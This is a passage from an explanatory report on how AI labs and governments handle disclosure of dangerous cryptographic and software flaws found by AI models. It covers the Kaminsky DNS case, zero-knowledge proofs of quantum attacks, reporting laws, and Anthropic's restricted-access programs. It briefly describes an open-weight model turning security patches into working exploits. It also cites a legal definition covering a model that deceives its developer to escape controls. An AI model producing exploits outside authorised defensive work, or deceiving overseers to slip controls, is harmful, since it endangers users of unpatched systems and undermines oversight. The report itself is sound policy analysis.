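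Each detail in a warning can help attackers find the flaw. Naming the algorithm helps them most, but even a list of safe alternatives narrows their search. The December statement, for example, excluded NIST's post-quantum standards from the affected algorithms. Defenders needed to know this to choose a replacement, and the companies could not tell them without telling everyone else. With ROCA, Bernstein and Lange reconstructed the attack from just a limited notice and a tool for recognizing weak keys.

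Fixes can also reveal a secret. Coppersmith published the design rules for DES only in 1994, but outsiders had already worked out several of them by studying the cipher. AI models have made this kind of work much faster for software. According to an October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. The attacks covered six releases and cost roughly $1,000 each.

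Repairing a program shows which lines of code were wrong, but replacing an algorithm does not show where the old one was weak. An organization that hurries to remove one algorithm while leaving others in place can still reveal which one it distrusts, even if it never explains why.

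## Warning the public without publishing the method

Replacing an algorithm is expensive, and organizations that are warned without being shown the method may not want to do it on the word of a company that benefits from making its models look powerful. The company can offer several kinds of evidence, including a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing why.

| What the finder releases | What the public learns | What an attacker learns | Why anyone should believe it |
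|---|---|---|---|
| A warning | What to install or stop using | Where to look | The finder's reputation, or experts who have seen the method |
| A fingerprint of the finding | Nothing until the finder publishes the document | Nothing | It proves the date, but not that the finding is correct |
| The answer to a public challenge | The attack works on a real example | The target is weak enough to break | Anyone can check the answer |
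| A zero-knowledge proof | A precise claim about the attack is true | The same claim | Anyone can check the proof, if the software is sound |
| A detection tool | Which files, keys or servers are suspect | What the tool looks for | People can test it on known examples |

### Kaminsky's DNS warning, 2008

In early 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky was looking for a faster way to stream video when he found a flaw in the design of DNS, the internet's address system. An attacker could use it to send a bank's customers to a false site or to intercept email. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008), some of Kaminsky's test attacks took ten seconds. He phoned Paul Vixie, whose organization supported the most common DNS software. Vixie understood the problem within a minute and told Kaminsky never to mention it on an insecure phone again.

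The flaw affected products from many vendors. On 31 March, DNS experts met in secret at Microsoft's campus in Redmond, and some flew there without knowing what the flaw was. CERT/CC then contacted about 150 vendors (Faber, 2008, *Responsible Disclosure*). Its first message was a survey that gave no details, and the second explained the flaw and the schedule. The public heard nothing for more than three months.

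The group chose a patch that was easy to install and would hide the exact flaw. A DNS server accepts an answer only if it carries the right random number. The patch gave attackers more to guess, raising the number of attempts a forgery would take from tens of thousands to billions. Edge (2008), in *Details of the DNS flaw revealed*, notes that the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein had built this defense into his own DNS program years earlier. Because the patch was a general defense against forged answers, it did not point directly to Kaminsky's technique. The vendors released their patches together on 8 July.

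Kaminsky asked researchers not to speculate in public for 30 days and promised to explain everything on 6 August at Black Hat, a security conference. Some suspected that he was promoting his talk. Administrators complained that they could not weigh the danger against the risk of installing the patch, which caused trouble with some firewalls. Thomas Ptacek of Matasano Security wrote that he doubted there was much to the announcement. Kaminsky explained the flaw to Ptacek and another skeptic, Dino Dai Zovi, in a private call, and both changed their minds.

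The German researcher Halvar Flake thought silence did more harm than speculation because speculation would help people understand the threat. After reading some basic material on DNS, he published a guess about the flaw. On 21 July, 13 days after the patch, natron (2008) told a security mailing list in *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?* that Flake had come close and that a post on Matasano's blog had filled in the rest. Matasano removed the post, but copies had already spread. In an apology quoted by eWeek, Ptacek said the company had published the post in error. Working attack code appeared two days after the leak, and by 30 July investigators had confirmed real attacks.

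The 13 days were still useful. Faber found that the share of home users' systems that were vulnerable fell from 70% to 47% over the first weekend. A group of servers improved more slowly, from 62% vulnerable at the start to 25% after a month. Faber concluded that the planned 30 days would have been enough and that the leak led to attacks before people had finished patching. Kaminsky had expected half of all servers to be patched after a year, but in *DNS 2008 and the new (old) nature of critical infrastructure* (2009), he reported about 66% well before then.

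The patch hid the flaw less well than the group had hoped. On the day the patch came out, Securosis' *Dan Kaminsky Discovers Fundamental Issue In DNS* (2008) called it good news that the fix did not immediately reveal the flaw. But Kaminsky (2008), in *Black Ops 2008*, said that the first outsider had worked out the flaw in about two days. Schneier, in *The DNS Vulnerability*, was surprised that the secret had lasted so long and was sure that criminals knew it before the public did, though he gave no evidence.

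Thirteen days helped because a fix was ready on the day of the warning. They would matter little in replacing an algorithm.

### Fingerprints and public challenges

A finder can prove when it made a discovery without saying what the discovery is. It describes the discovery in a document, computes the document's fingerprint with a secure hash function, and publishes only the fingerprint. If it releases the document later, anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint. Cryptographers call this a commitment. Nobody can recover the text from the fingerprint, but someone who guesses the exact text can confirm the guess, so the finder should add a long random number to a short document.

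The hash function must resist collisions. With MD5, a dishonest company could prepare two documents with the same hash, each naming a different algorithm, and later reveal whichever turned out to be right.

A commitment gives defenders nothing to act on, and the document it commits to may be wrong. The main use of a commitment is to protect the finder's claim to credit. A company that can prove it was first has less reason to rush to publish when it suspects that a rival is close to the same discovery.

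A public challenge is more convincing. Suppose a skeptic generates a new pair of keys, publishes the public key, and asks the company to sign a sentence the skeptic has chosen. A valid signature would show that the company can forge signatures, and producing it within a time limit would show that the attack is practical. Attackers would learn that the algorithm can be broken at that key size, but not how.

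The challenge must have a harmless answer. The SHAttered team published two files to prove its result, and within three days people were using them to make new collisions. A signature on a harmless sentence, made with a key that nobody uses, would be much safer.

A challenge can confirm an attack only if somebody can carry it out, which rules out attacks that take 2^89 operations or need a quantum computer nobody has built.

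### Google's zero-knowledge proof, 2026

In March 2026, Google announced an attack of the second kind. Its researchers had found a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography with fewer resources. This cryptography protects web connections, software updates and most cryptocurrencies. Such a computer could use an algorithm that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994 to work out a private key from the public key.

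Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of its memory, could break the elliptic curve cryptography that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. That was nearly 20 times lower than earlier estimates. Google's current chip has 105 qubits, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*, so the machine would need almost 5,000 times as many.

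The calculation would take 18 to 23 minutes, or about half that if the machine did the first part before it knew the public key. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a payment. A thief with such a machine might therefore intercept a payment, work out the sender's private key and redirect the money before the network recorded the payment.

Google's team had previously published its quantum circuits, the exact sequences of operations that an attack would use. This time it withheld them for fear of helping attackers. But it wanted people to know what resources an attack would need, because those who overestimate them may put off migrating. It also worried that an unsupported claim could damage confidence in cryptocurrencies. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) said that Google had consulted the US government,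 and urged other research teams to follow its example.

To support the estimate, the team published a zero-knowledge proof. It wrote a program that takes a secret circuit as input and works in four steps:

1. It computes the circuit's fingerprint with SHA-256, a member of the SHA-2 family, which commits Google to that circuit.
2. It uses the circuit's own data to generate 9,024 random-looking test inputs, so that Google cannot pick easy ones.
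3. It simulates the circuit on every input and stops if any answer is wrong.
4. It checks that the circuit stays within stated limits on qubits and operations.

Google ran this program inside software that produces a short proof that the program finished successfully. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the circuit.

A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with a probability of at most 0.99^9024, or about 1 in 2^130. The probability has to be this low because a cheater could keep altering a faulty circuit until one version passed, as each change produces new test inputs. Errors on fewer than 1% of inputs don't matter much, since they would make the whole attack fail at most 1% of the time.

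The circuit performs only one step of the attack, and a quantum computer would repeat that step 28 times. In the faster version, each step needs at most 2.1 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time. Looking up stored values adds about 200,000 per step. The total for all 28 steps is about 64 million, within the 70 million Google announced.

The proof supports this count, but not the figure of 500,000 physical qubits or the running time in minutes. Those depend on assumptions about hardware, such as an error rate of about one in a thousand operations.

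The proof is also only as reliable as the software behind it. In *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes finding bugs in Google's program and using them to forge a proof of an impossibly good circuit. Google's original checking software accepted the forgery. Google fixed the bugs, which did not affect its scientific claims. Trail of Bits could find them only because Google had published the program. It argues that such proofs still require trust, but in software and the people who write it instead of in scientific experts.

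### How long Google's circuits stayed secret

On 1 June, two months after Google withheld its circuits, a researcher at the French institute Inria published complete circuits with similar resource requirements. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, reported about 1.5% more qubits than Google's versions but 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. Unlike the proof, the new circuits gave outsiders a design they could study and improve.

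Craig Gidney, one of Google's authors, congratulated Schrottenloher the same day. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) admitted that the team had not expected the secret to last the year. Four months before releasing the proof, the team had published a more compact way to multiply in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Multiplication is also the part of the elliptic-curve circuit that uses the most resources, so anyone who read the earlier paper could apply the idea.

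Gidney thinks such secrecy would fail even without this kind of clue. Like any warning, a proof shows that there is something to find, and in a field as small as quantum computing, the attention could multiply the number of people working on the problem by a hundred. Criminals and governments would also learn from the proof whom to threaten if they want the method. Gidney concluded, "We should just publish openly."

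In September, Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) reported in *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* that circuits from an open project called ECDSA.Fail needed fewer resources than the limits Google had stated for its faster version. They cautioned that a strict comparison wasn't possible because the counting and testing differed.

Gidney's experience is good evidence that a proof does little to slow rediscovery, although Google's earlier paper made this secret unusually easy to uncover. It is weaker evidence for publishing every attack. No machine can run Schrottenloher's circuits, so they put nobody in immediate danger, unlike an attack that works on ordinary computers.

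### Detection tools

Some tools protect people without showing how an attack works. Three days after the DNS patch, administrators could use a public test to see whether their servers were still vulnerable. The test checked only for the defense that the patch had already revealed, so attackers learned nothing new from it.

Marc Stevens wrote software that detects files made by a collision attack. These attacks rely on particular patterns of small differences between two files. Given one file, the software tries each known pattern, works out what the matching file would contain, and checks whether the two would collide. An ordinary file almost never produces such a collision, so false alarms are very rare.

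The user does not need both files, which is important because the victim of a forgery usually sees only one. Stevens recognized the attack behind Flame from the forged certificate alone.

Anyone can read the software's list of patterns, but an attacker who wants to avoid them must find a new pattern that still makes a collision practical to compute. The list also reveals little, because researchers had already published the attacks it is based on. A tool for detecting an unpublished attack would reveal more, as the ROCA detection tool did. A company could run the check on its own servers and return only the result, but people would then have to send it their files.

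Detection works for forgeries because they leave something to examine. If an attacker decrypts recorded traffic, the victim has no file to test.

### What open publication adds

Withholding a method also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in it. On 10 April 2024, Chen's *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* announced a fast quantum algorithm for learning with errors (LWE), a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Smart's *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* explained that most of the post-quantum algorithms NIST had selected depend on LWE.

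In *That IACR preprint* (2024), the quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson thought the result would be "an extremely big deal" if correct, though it did not quite break the main lattice-based systems. In *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (2024), Schneier was not surprised, because he thought researchers had not analyzed these systems enough for anyone to be confident in them.

Specialists in lattices and quantum algorithms began checking the paper. On 18 April, eight days after it appeared, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the ninth step of the algorithm. Chen thanked them, said there was no obvious way to repair it, and withdrew the main claim. Cryptography Engineering's *A quick post on Chen’s algorithm* (2024), written while the experts were still checking, included the correction the next day.

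If Chen had issued only a warning, Wu and Vidick would have had nothing to check. Organizations might have delayed their move to post-quantum algorithms, or chosen worse ones, because of a mistake. A commitment would have proved only that Chen had written the paper by 10 April. Chen could not have demonstrated the attack by solving a challenge, because nobody had a quantum computer that could run it. A zero-knowledge proof would have required a version of the argument that a computer could check, and Chen would probably have found the error while preparing it.

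A company that withholds a method can recover some of this scrutiny by showing it to outside reviewers in confidence. But it has to choose them in advance, without knowing who is likely to spot a mistake, and any of them might leak the method. Kaminsky's private call persuaded two influential skeptics, but the details then leaked through the company where one of them worked.

A practical attack needs few reviewers, because a single successful challenge can show that it works. If nobody can run the attack yet, experts can judge it only by reading the argument, so it needs many reviewers, but publishing it is also less dangerous.

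## Who is told first and who decides

A company that keeps an attack secret still has to warn somebody so defenders can prepare. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when, although no US law clearly required this. In the 1970s, the government tried to control private cryptography research by law but ended up asking researchers to cooperate voluntarily.

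### The secrecy orders of 1978

In October 1977, the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, one of its computer scientists. Six months later, the Patent Office ordered Davida to keep the device secret, without giving a reason or an end date. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that Davida faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he described it to anyone except federal agents.

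The legal basis was a 1951 law that lets the government issue orders blocking patents whose publication might harm national security. More than 4,000 of these orders were in force at the time. Three engineers in Seattle received one for a cheap voice scrambler they hoped to sell. According to an NSA history quoted in *Newly unclassified NSA document on cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), the agency's director, Bobby Inman, requested that order after deciding to "err on the side of national security".

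Both orders caused public protests. The government lifted Davida's in June 1978 and the engineers' in October. In a July letter, Bremer (1978) explained that applicants could formally ask the government to lift an order, usually because the material was already public. The university had not used this procedure, and its administrators had apparently settled the matter by other means.

Such a secrecy order applies only to a patent application, so it can't stop a company that never tries to patent its attack. Export law is broader. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the government had used it to restrict what researchers could present at open scientific meetings, because foreigners might be listening. In 1977, an NSA employee warned a conference's organizers that its cryptography papers might break the arms export law. According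 to a Senate committee, the employee was acting alone. The conference went ahead, but professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would support the presenters if there was trouble.

Research funding gave the government another way to control publication. In 1980, the NSA objected to grant proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA, arguing that publishing the likely results would harm national security. The National Science Foundation funded both anyway. Adleman's grant required him to report any result that might need to be classified and to wait up to 60 days for a review before publishing it.

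### Voluntary review, 1980 to 1982

In 1980, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. They considered requiring researchers to submit every cryptography paper to the NSA but rejected the idea. Without security clearances, the members could not judge how much secrecy was necessary, and they thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

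Under the scheme they proposed, authors could send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would suggest changes or delays and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither the author nor the journal had to accept the result.

Davida was the only member of the group to vote against the scheme. He argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge that applied to real systems, and that a voluntary system might become compulsory.

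By 1982, researchers had submitted about 46 papers to the NSA for review. The agency objected to only two, and it reached an agreement with the researchers in both cases. The scheme never became compulsory, and researchers gradually stopped using it. The NSA also worried that a "blockbuster" paper might reach other readers through a journal while the agency was still reviewing it.

Similarly, in 1989 Xerox decided not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on new ciphers, at the NSA's request. But a reviewer had passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

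Review led to few objections, so it was a light burden, but this doesn't show that it protected anything, because researchers with sensitive papers did not have to take part. Wallerstein thought the scheme was workable because only a few dozen people studied cryptography in the open, they published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA was competent to judge them. Academic cryptography has since grown far too large for this. The AI companies with the strongest models are few enough for a similar scheme, but their models can produce results much faster than a few dozen professors could.

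### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government also finds flaws itself and keeps some secret for spying. Healey and Daniel (2026) recall in *After the Flood* that some flaws were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to tell the software's maker. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the maker about a flaw or keep it secret. "Equities" here means the competing interests of its agencies.

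The White House published the rules in a charter in November 2017. Ten departments and agencies sit on the review board: Defense, State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce, the CIA, the budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department and runs the board's secretariat.

The board considers how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence or police work, and asks whether the agencies could get the same information another way. It also considers the effect on relations with companies and foreign governments if they learned that the United States had kept the flaw secret.

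The charter favors disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. At least once a year, the board must reconsider every flaw it keeps secret. The public can't check how closely the government follows this preference, because the government has reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023 but not how many it kept secret.

The process covers newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known, and the charter counts a flaw as publicly known once the product's vendor is aware of it. Flaws that outside researchers report for quick disclosure are also exempt. The process was not designed for flaws that companies report to the government. If an AI company reports an ordinary software flaw to both the vendor and the government, the board has nothing to decide.

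A weakness in an algorithm fits these rules badly because there is no vendor to inform. An agency might bring the weakness to the board, but the charter does not clearly require this. The charter also allows agreements with private companies to limit what the government may disclose. A lab that reports an attack should therefore get a written agreement on how the government may use the attack and when the public will be warned.

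### An agency that breaks codes and protects them

The NSA's job is to read foreign governments' communications and to protect those of the United States. An attack on a widely used algorithm would help with the first task and make the second harder. A lab that reports such an attack to the government gives it to an organization with good reasons to use it, and perhaps to want others to replace the algorithm slowly.

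The NSA's record supports both trust and suspicion. It helped IBM strengthen DES against an attack that outsiders did not know about. In January 2020, it told Microsoft about a flaw in how Windows checked certificates, which a spy could have used to forge signatures. But NIST withdrew a random number generator from its standards in 2014 after press reports that the NSA had planted a weakness in it. The NSA also kept the Windows flaw behind WannaCry secret for years, until somebody stole its tools.

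A 1981 report for NTIA criticized US policy for treating civilian cryptography as a threat to national security, and argued that weak protection of civilian communications might itself become one. This argument is much stronger now that banks, hospitals and power companies depend on the same algorithms as the government.

AI may also worsen the NSA's conflict of interest. If models help software makers find and fix flaws faster, governments will have fewer ways into other people's computers, as Ofonagoro (2026) suggests in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*. Each attack that still works would then be worth more to an intelligence agency.

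There is still a case for telling the NSA, because few other organizations can judge a new attack, protect a written description of it and warn the operators of military and government systems. The agency may also know whether a foreign government is already using the same method, while an AI company can't find that out. In December 2026, the NSA publicly urged a faster migration, so the defenders inside the government seem to have prevailed, at least in that case.

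A lab can limit the problem by also telling an agency without a spying role, such as NIST or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies protect their systems. Either agency would find it harder to stay silent once it knew of the danger.

### Reporting rules in China, Europe and US states

Other governments have made some reporting compulsory. The table compares four sets of rules.

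| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2021 vulnerability rules | Makers of network products | Any flaw they learn of in their products | 48 hours | The industry ministry |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, from September 2026 | Makers of digital products | Flaws that attackers are using, and severe security incidents | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 hours for details | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency |
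| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | Developers of frontier AI models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The state's emergency services office |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier AI models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | The state's financial services department |

China's rules give its government early knowledge of unfixed flaws. They also forbid people to share unpublished flaws with foreign organizations other than the product's maker. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, concluded in 2023 that reports of flaws reached organizations working with China's main civilian intelligence agency.

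The case of Log4j, widely used free software, shows how the rules affect researchers. In November 2021, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba found a very serious flaw in it and told its developers, as coordinated disclosure recommends. The industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not also told the ministry promptly.

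The rules were written for flaws in products and may not cover a mathematical attack on an algorithm. But a Chinese company that uses the algorithm in its products might well feel obliged to report such an attack. If a Chinese lab found the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping secret, the Chinese government could know about them within two days.

The European law is narrower, because makers have to report a flaw only once attackers are using it. An AI company that has found an attack nobody has used therefore doesn't have to report it, though it may choose to. A national response team can delay passing a report to other countries if spreading it would be dangerous. While the law was being debated in 2023, dozens of security experts objected that a collection of unfixed flaws would attract hackers and tempt intelligence agencies. Limiting the duty to flaws that attackers already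 use reduces that danger but doesn't remove it.

The two American state laws cover incidents, not discoveries. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes injuries or deaths caused by stolen model weights or by a model out of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. New York based its law closely on California's. Under these definitions, it is not an incident when a model finds an attack because researchers asked it to.

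Another part of SB 53 comes closer by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A broken algorithm could do that much damage, but the definition also requires the model to contribute in a specific way, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If criminals learned a method from a model's research and used it themselves, the law probably would not apply.

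Bills in other states have a similar gap. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviewed ten of them and found that they regulate AI developers but don't legally protect researchers who use AI to look for flaws. A Michigan bill, for example, counts a cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model" as a critical risk. Under such a law, an independent researcher who used a public model to find a weakness would have no duty to report it, and might worry about the consequences of reporting it.

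### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

At the federal level there are only voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four commitments:

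- controls that monitor what a model can do, including in cybersecurity, and keep it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the others' reports.

The accord created no legal duties. Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that the government announced no way to enforce it. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies will reduce the danger. But liability would be hard to apply to a secret discovery, because a lab might be sued whether it published an attack or kept quiet about it.

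On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) reports that the task force answers to the president and his chief of staff, and that it will consult groups including consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure.

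None of the task force's four named members comes from NIST or CISA. Its chairman oversees the intelligence agencies, which benefit from undisclosed attacks. The task force might still consult the right people, but its membership does little to balance the NSA's conflict of interest.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed on dates with the task force in early December. By 31 December, each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies will set minimum standards for those controls and aim to have the board committee meet. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

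These commitments cover how companies control their models and include no rule on whom to tell about a dangerous discovery. Clayton nevertheless cited the accord on 5 December when he called on AI companies to act responsibly (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). The auditors could help by checking how well a company protects its secret findings and whether it keeps its promises to warn people.

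The government already has a more specific system for ordinary software flaws: Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse launched in July for sharing and fixing flaws that AI has found (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Experts told Geller (2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*) that the government had promised too much, but that Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to fix first. It would be less useful when the flaw is in an algorithm that can't be patched.

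### Who hears late, and what early knowledge is worth

Any private warning leaves somebody out. In a joint statement on 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said the government was bringing together AI developers, cloud companies, chip makers and critical infrastructure operators. The statement did not mention foreign governments, volunteer software developers or small businesses. The government may have contacted some of them privately, but earlier cases give reason for concern. Estonia heard about its faulty identity cards seven months after the chip maker did, and smaller cloud companies learned of Spectre from the news.

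Volunteers who maintain free cryptographic libraries need to start early because much of the internet runs on their code, but they usually work in public, where anyone can see what they change. Under the OpenAI plan that Zorz described, maintainers decide who hears first, but an algorithm that appears in hundreds of libraries has no single group of maintainers to make that decision.

Allied governments and their companies rely on the same algorithms as Americans. Telling them makes a leak more likely, but leaving them out slows American companies, because a bank in New York can't finish its migration until its partners in Frankfurt have started theirs.

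Giving a rival government advance notice is harder to justify, because that government might use the attack before others could protect themselves. But ordinary people in rival countries need protection too. A public warning that leaves out the method reaches them on the same day as everyone else, which is a reason to keep the private stage short.

Early knowledge is also worth money. Caputo and colleagues report that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged during the week of warnings in December, while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Anyone who knew a warning was coming could have profited from both, though there is no public evidence that anyone did.

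The same question came up with Spectre and Meltdown. Intel's chief executive sold about $39 million of company shares in November 2017, after Google had told Intel about the flaws but before the public knew. Intel said the sale was unrelated to the flaws. A lab can reduce such suspicions by recording who learned of a finding and when, and by forbidding those people to trade in assets that the news might affect. Government officials who are warned about a finding should follow the same rule.

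Early notice also benefits AI companies by letting them protect their own systems first. This is hard to avoid, since they found the problem. But a company should not wait until its own migration is finished to warn others.

### A lab, a government or an independent body

The main reason to let the lab decide is that it understands the attack and can act within days. It can also warn people in many countries without waiting for a government to agree. Davida's case shows why this freedom matters. Officials stopped him from discussing his own work, gave no reason, and backed down only after protests.

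A lab that is selling shares or competing for customers has a reason to exaggerate a frightening discovery. A lab may also want to hide a finding that could bring regulation or lawsuits. And it has little idea which hospitals, weapons or payment systems depend on the affected algorithm.

A government can find out much of this and can order its own agencies to migrate. In a democracy, voters and courts can also hold it responsible for a bad decision once they learn of it. These are good reasons to consult it early, but weaker reasons to let it veto a public warning, because a government that wants to use the attack could delay the warning indefinitely, and people in other countries have no say in its decision.

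An independent body might include cryptographers, standards organizations, infrastructure operators and representatives of several countries. It would have less to gain from secrecy or publicity. But somebody would have to appoint and pay its members, and each person who learns the method could leak it. A new body would also have no power to make anyone migrate. Keeping the group small and choosing its members in advance could avoid some of these problems. It would also help to have them decide only the date and wording of a warning, because most of them could do that without seeing the full method.

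The review scheme of the early 1980s already combined all three. The NSA gave its opinion, a panel with a majority from outside the agency could hear an appeal, and the author made the final decision. An AI company could adopt a similar arrangement and add a fixed date on which it will issue a public warning unless the panel agrees to a delay. The government would still have time to prepare, but it could not block the warning by refusing to agree to it.

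## Restricting access to the models that find software flaws

A lab can restrict access to a model that finds flaws, as well as withhold the details of the flaws it finds. Withholding the details of one flaw protects the users of one product, but a model that can find thousands of flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to its newest model instead of releasing it to the public.

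### Project Glasswing

The model was Claude Mythos Preview, which later found the HAWK and AES attacks. In *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic (2026) announced on 7 April that the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, and automatic tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance and could also write programs to exploit them.

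Anthropic expected other developers to have models similar to Mythos Preview soon, and wanted defenders to find and fix as many flaws as possible before then. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The developer Simon Willison supported restricting access (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*).

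Partners could use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for this work and donated $4 million to open-source security organizations. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

At first, partners could not share their findings outside the program. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had dropped this rule and now let them share findings, tools and code with regulators, software maintainers or the public, provided they followed responsible-disclosure standards. The old rule was a weakness because companies build their products from many of the same components, so a flaw that one partner finds may also affect companies outside the program.

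### Wider access in steps

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organizations (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that these included companies in power, water, health care and communications. It also cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had received access.

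A week later, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use. Its safeguards block security work that could serve attackers as well as defenders. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described another way to limit misuse. Business customers could now use a tool called Claude Security to scan their code with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't give the model instructions, so they can't ask it for an attack.

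Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for more direct access at three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out.

| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals, including open-source maintainers | Responding to incidents, studying malicious software, checking whether flaws are real | No default limit | 2 days |
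| Red Team Access | Organizations whose staff test systems by attacking them | Authorized test attacks and the tools for them | Up to 75 | 2 weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organizations that test critical systems such as power grids | The highest-risk authorized tests | Up to 25 | None |

Applicants for every tier must verify their identity. For the two higher tiers, organizations must also run background checks and control the devices their staff use. Anthropic normally keeps records of how members use the models to detect misuse. It bans some activities in every tier, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data. Members of Project Glasswing moved to Specialized Access, the tier with the strongest capabilities. Anthropic reviews every application for that tier together with the US government.

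OpenAI also limited its model GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders on 30 April, under a program called Trusted Access for Cyber, according to the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). OpenAI had earlier criticized Anthropic for restricting Mythos, according to a TechCrunch headline quoted in the newsletter. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that by late June OpenAI had made a newer model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive. Google limited its Gemini Cyber model to vetted defenders in early September, as the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported.

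### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't check who uses the model or withdraw it later. But it can delay publication or weaken the model first. Two Chinese labs tried these approaches in 2026.

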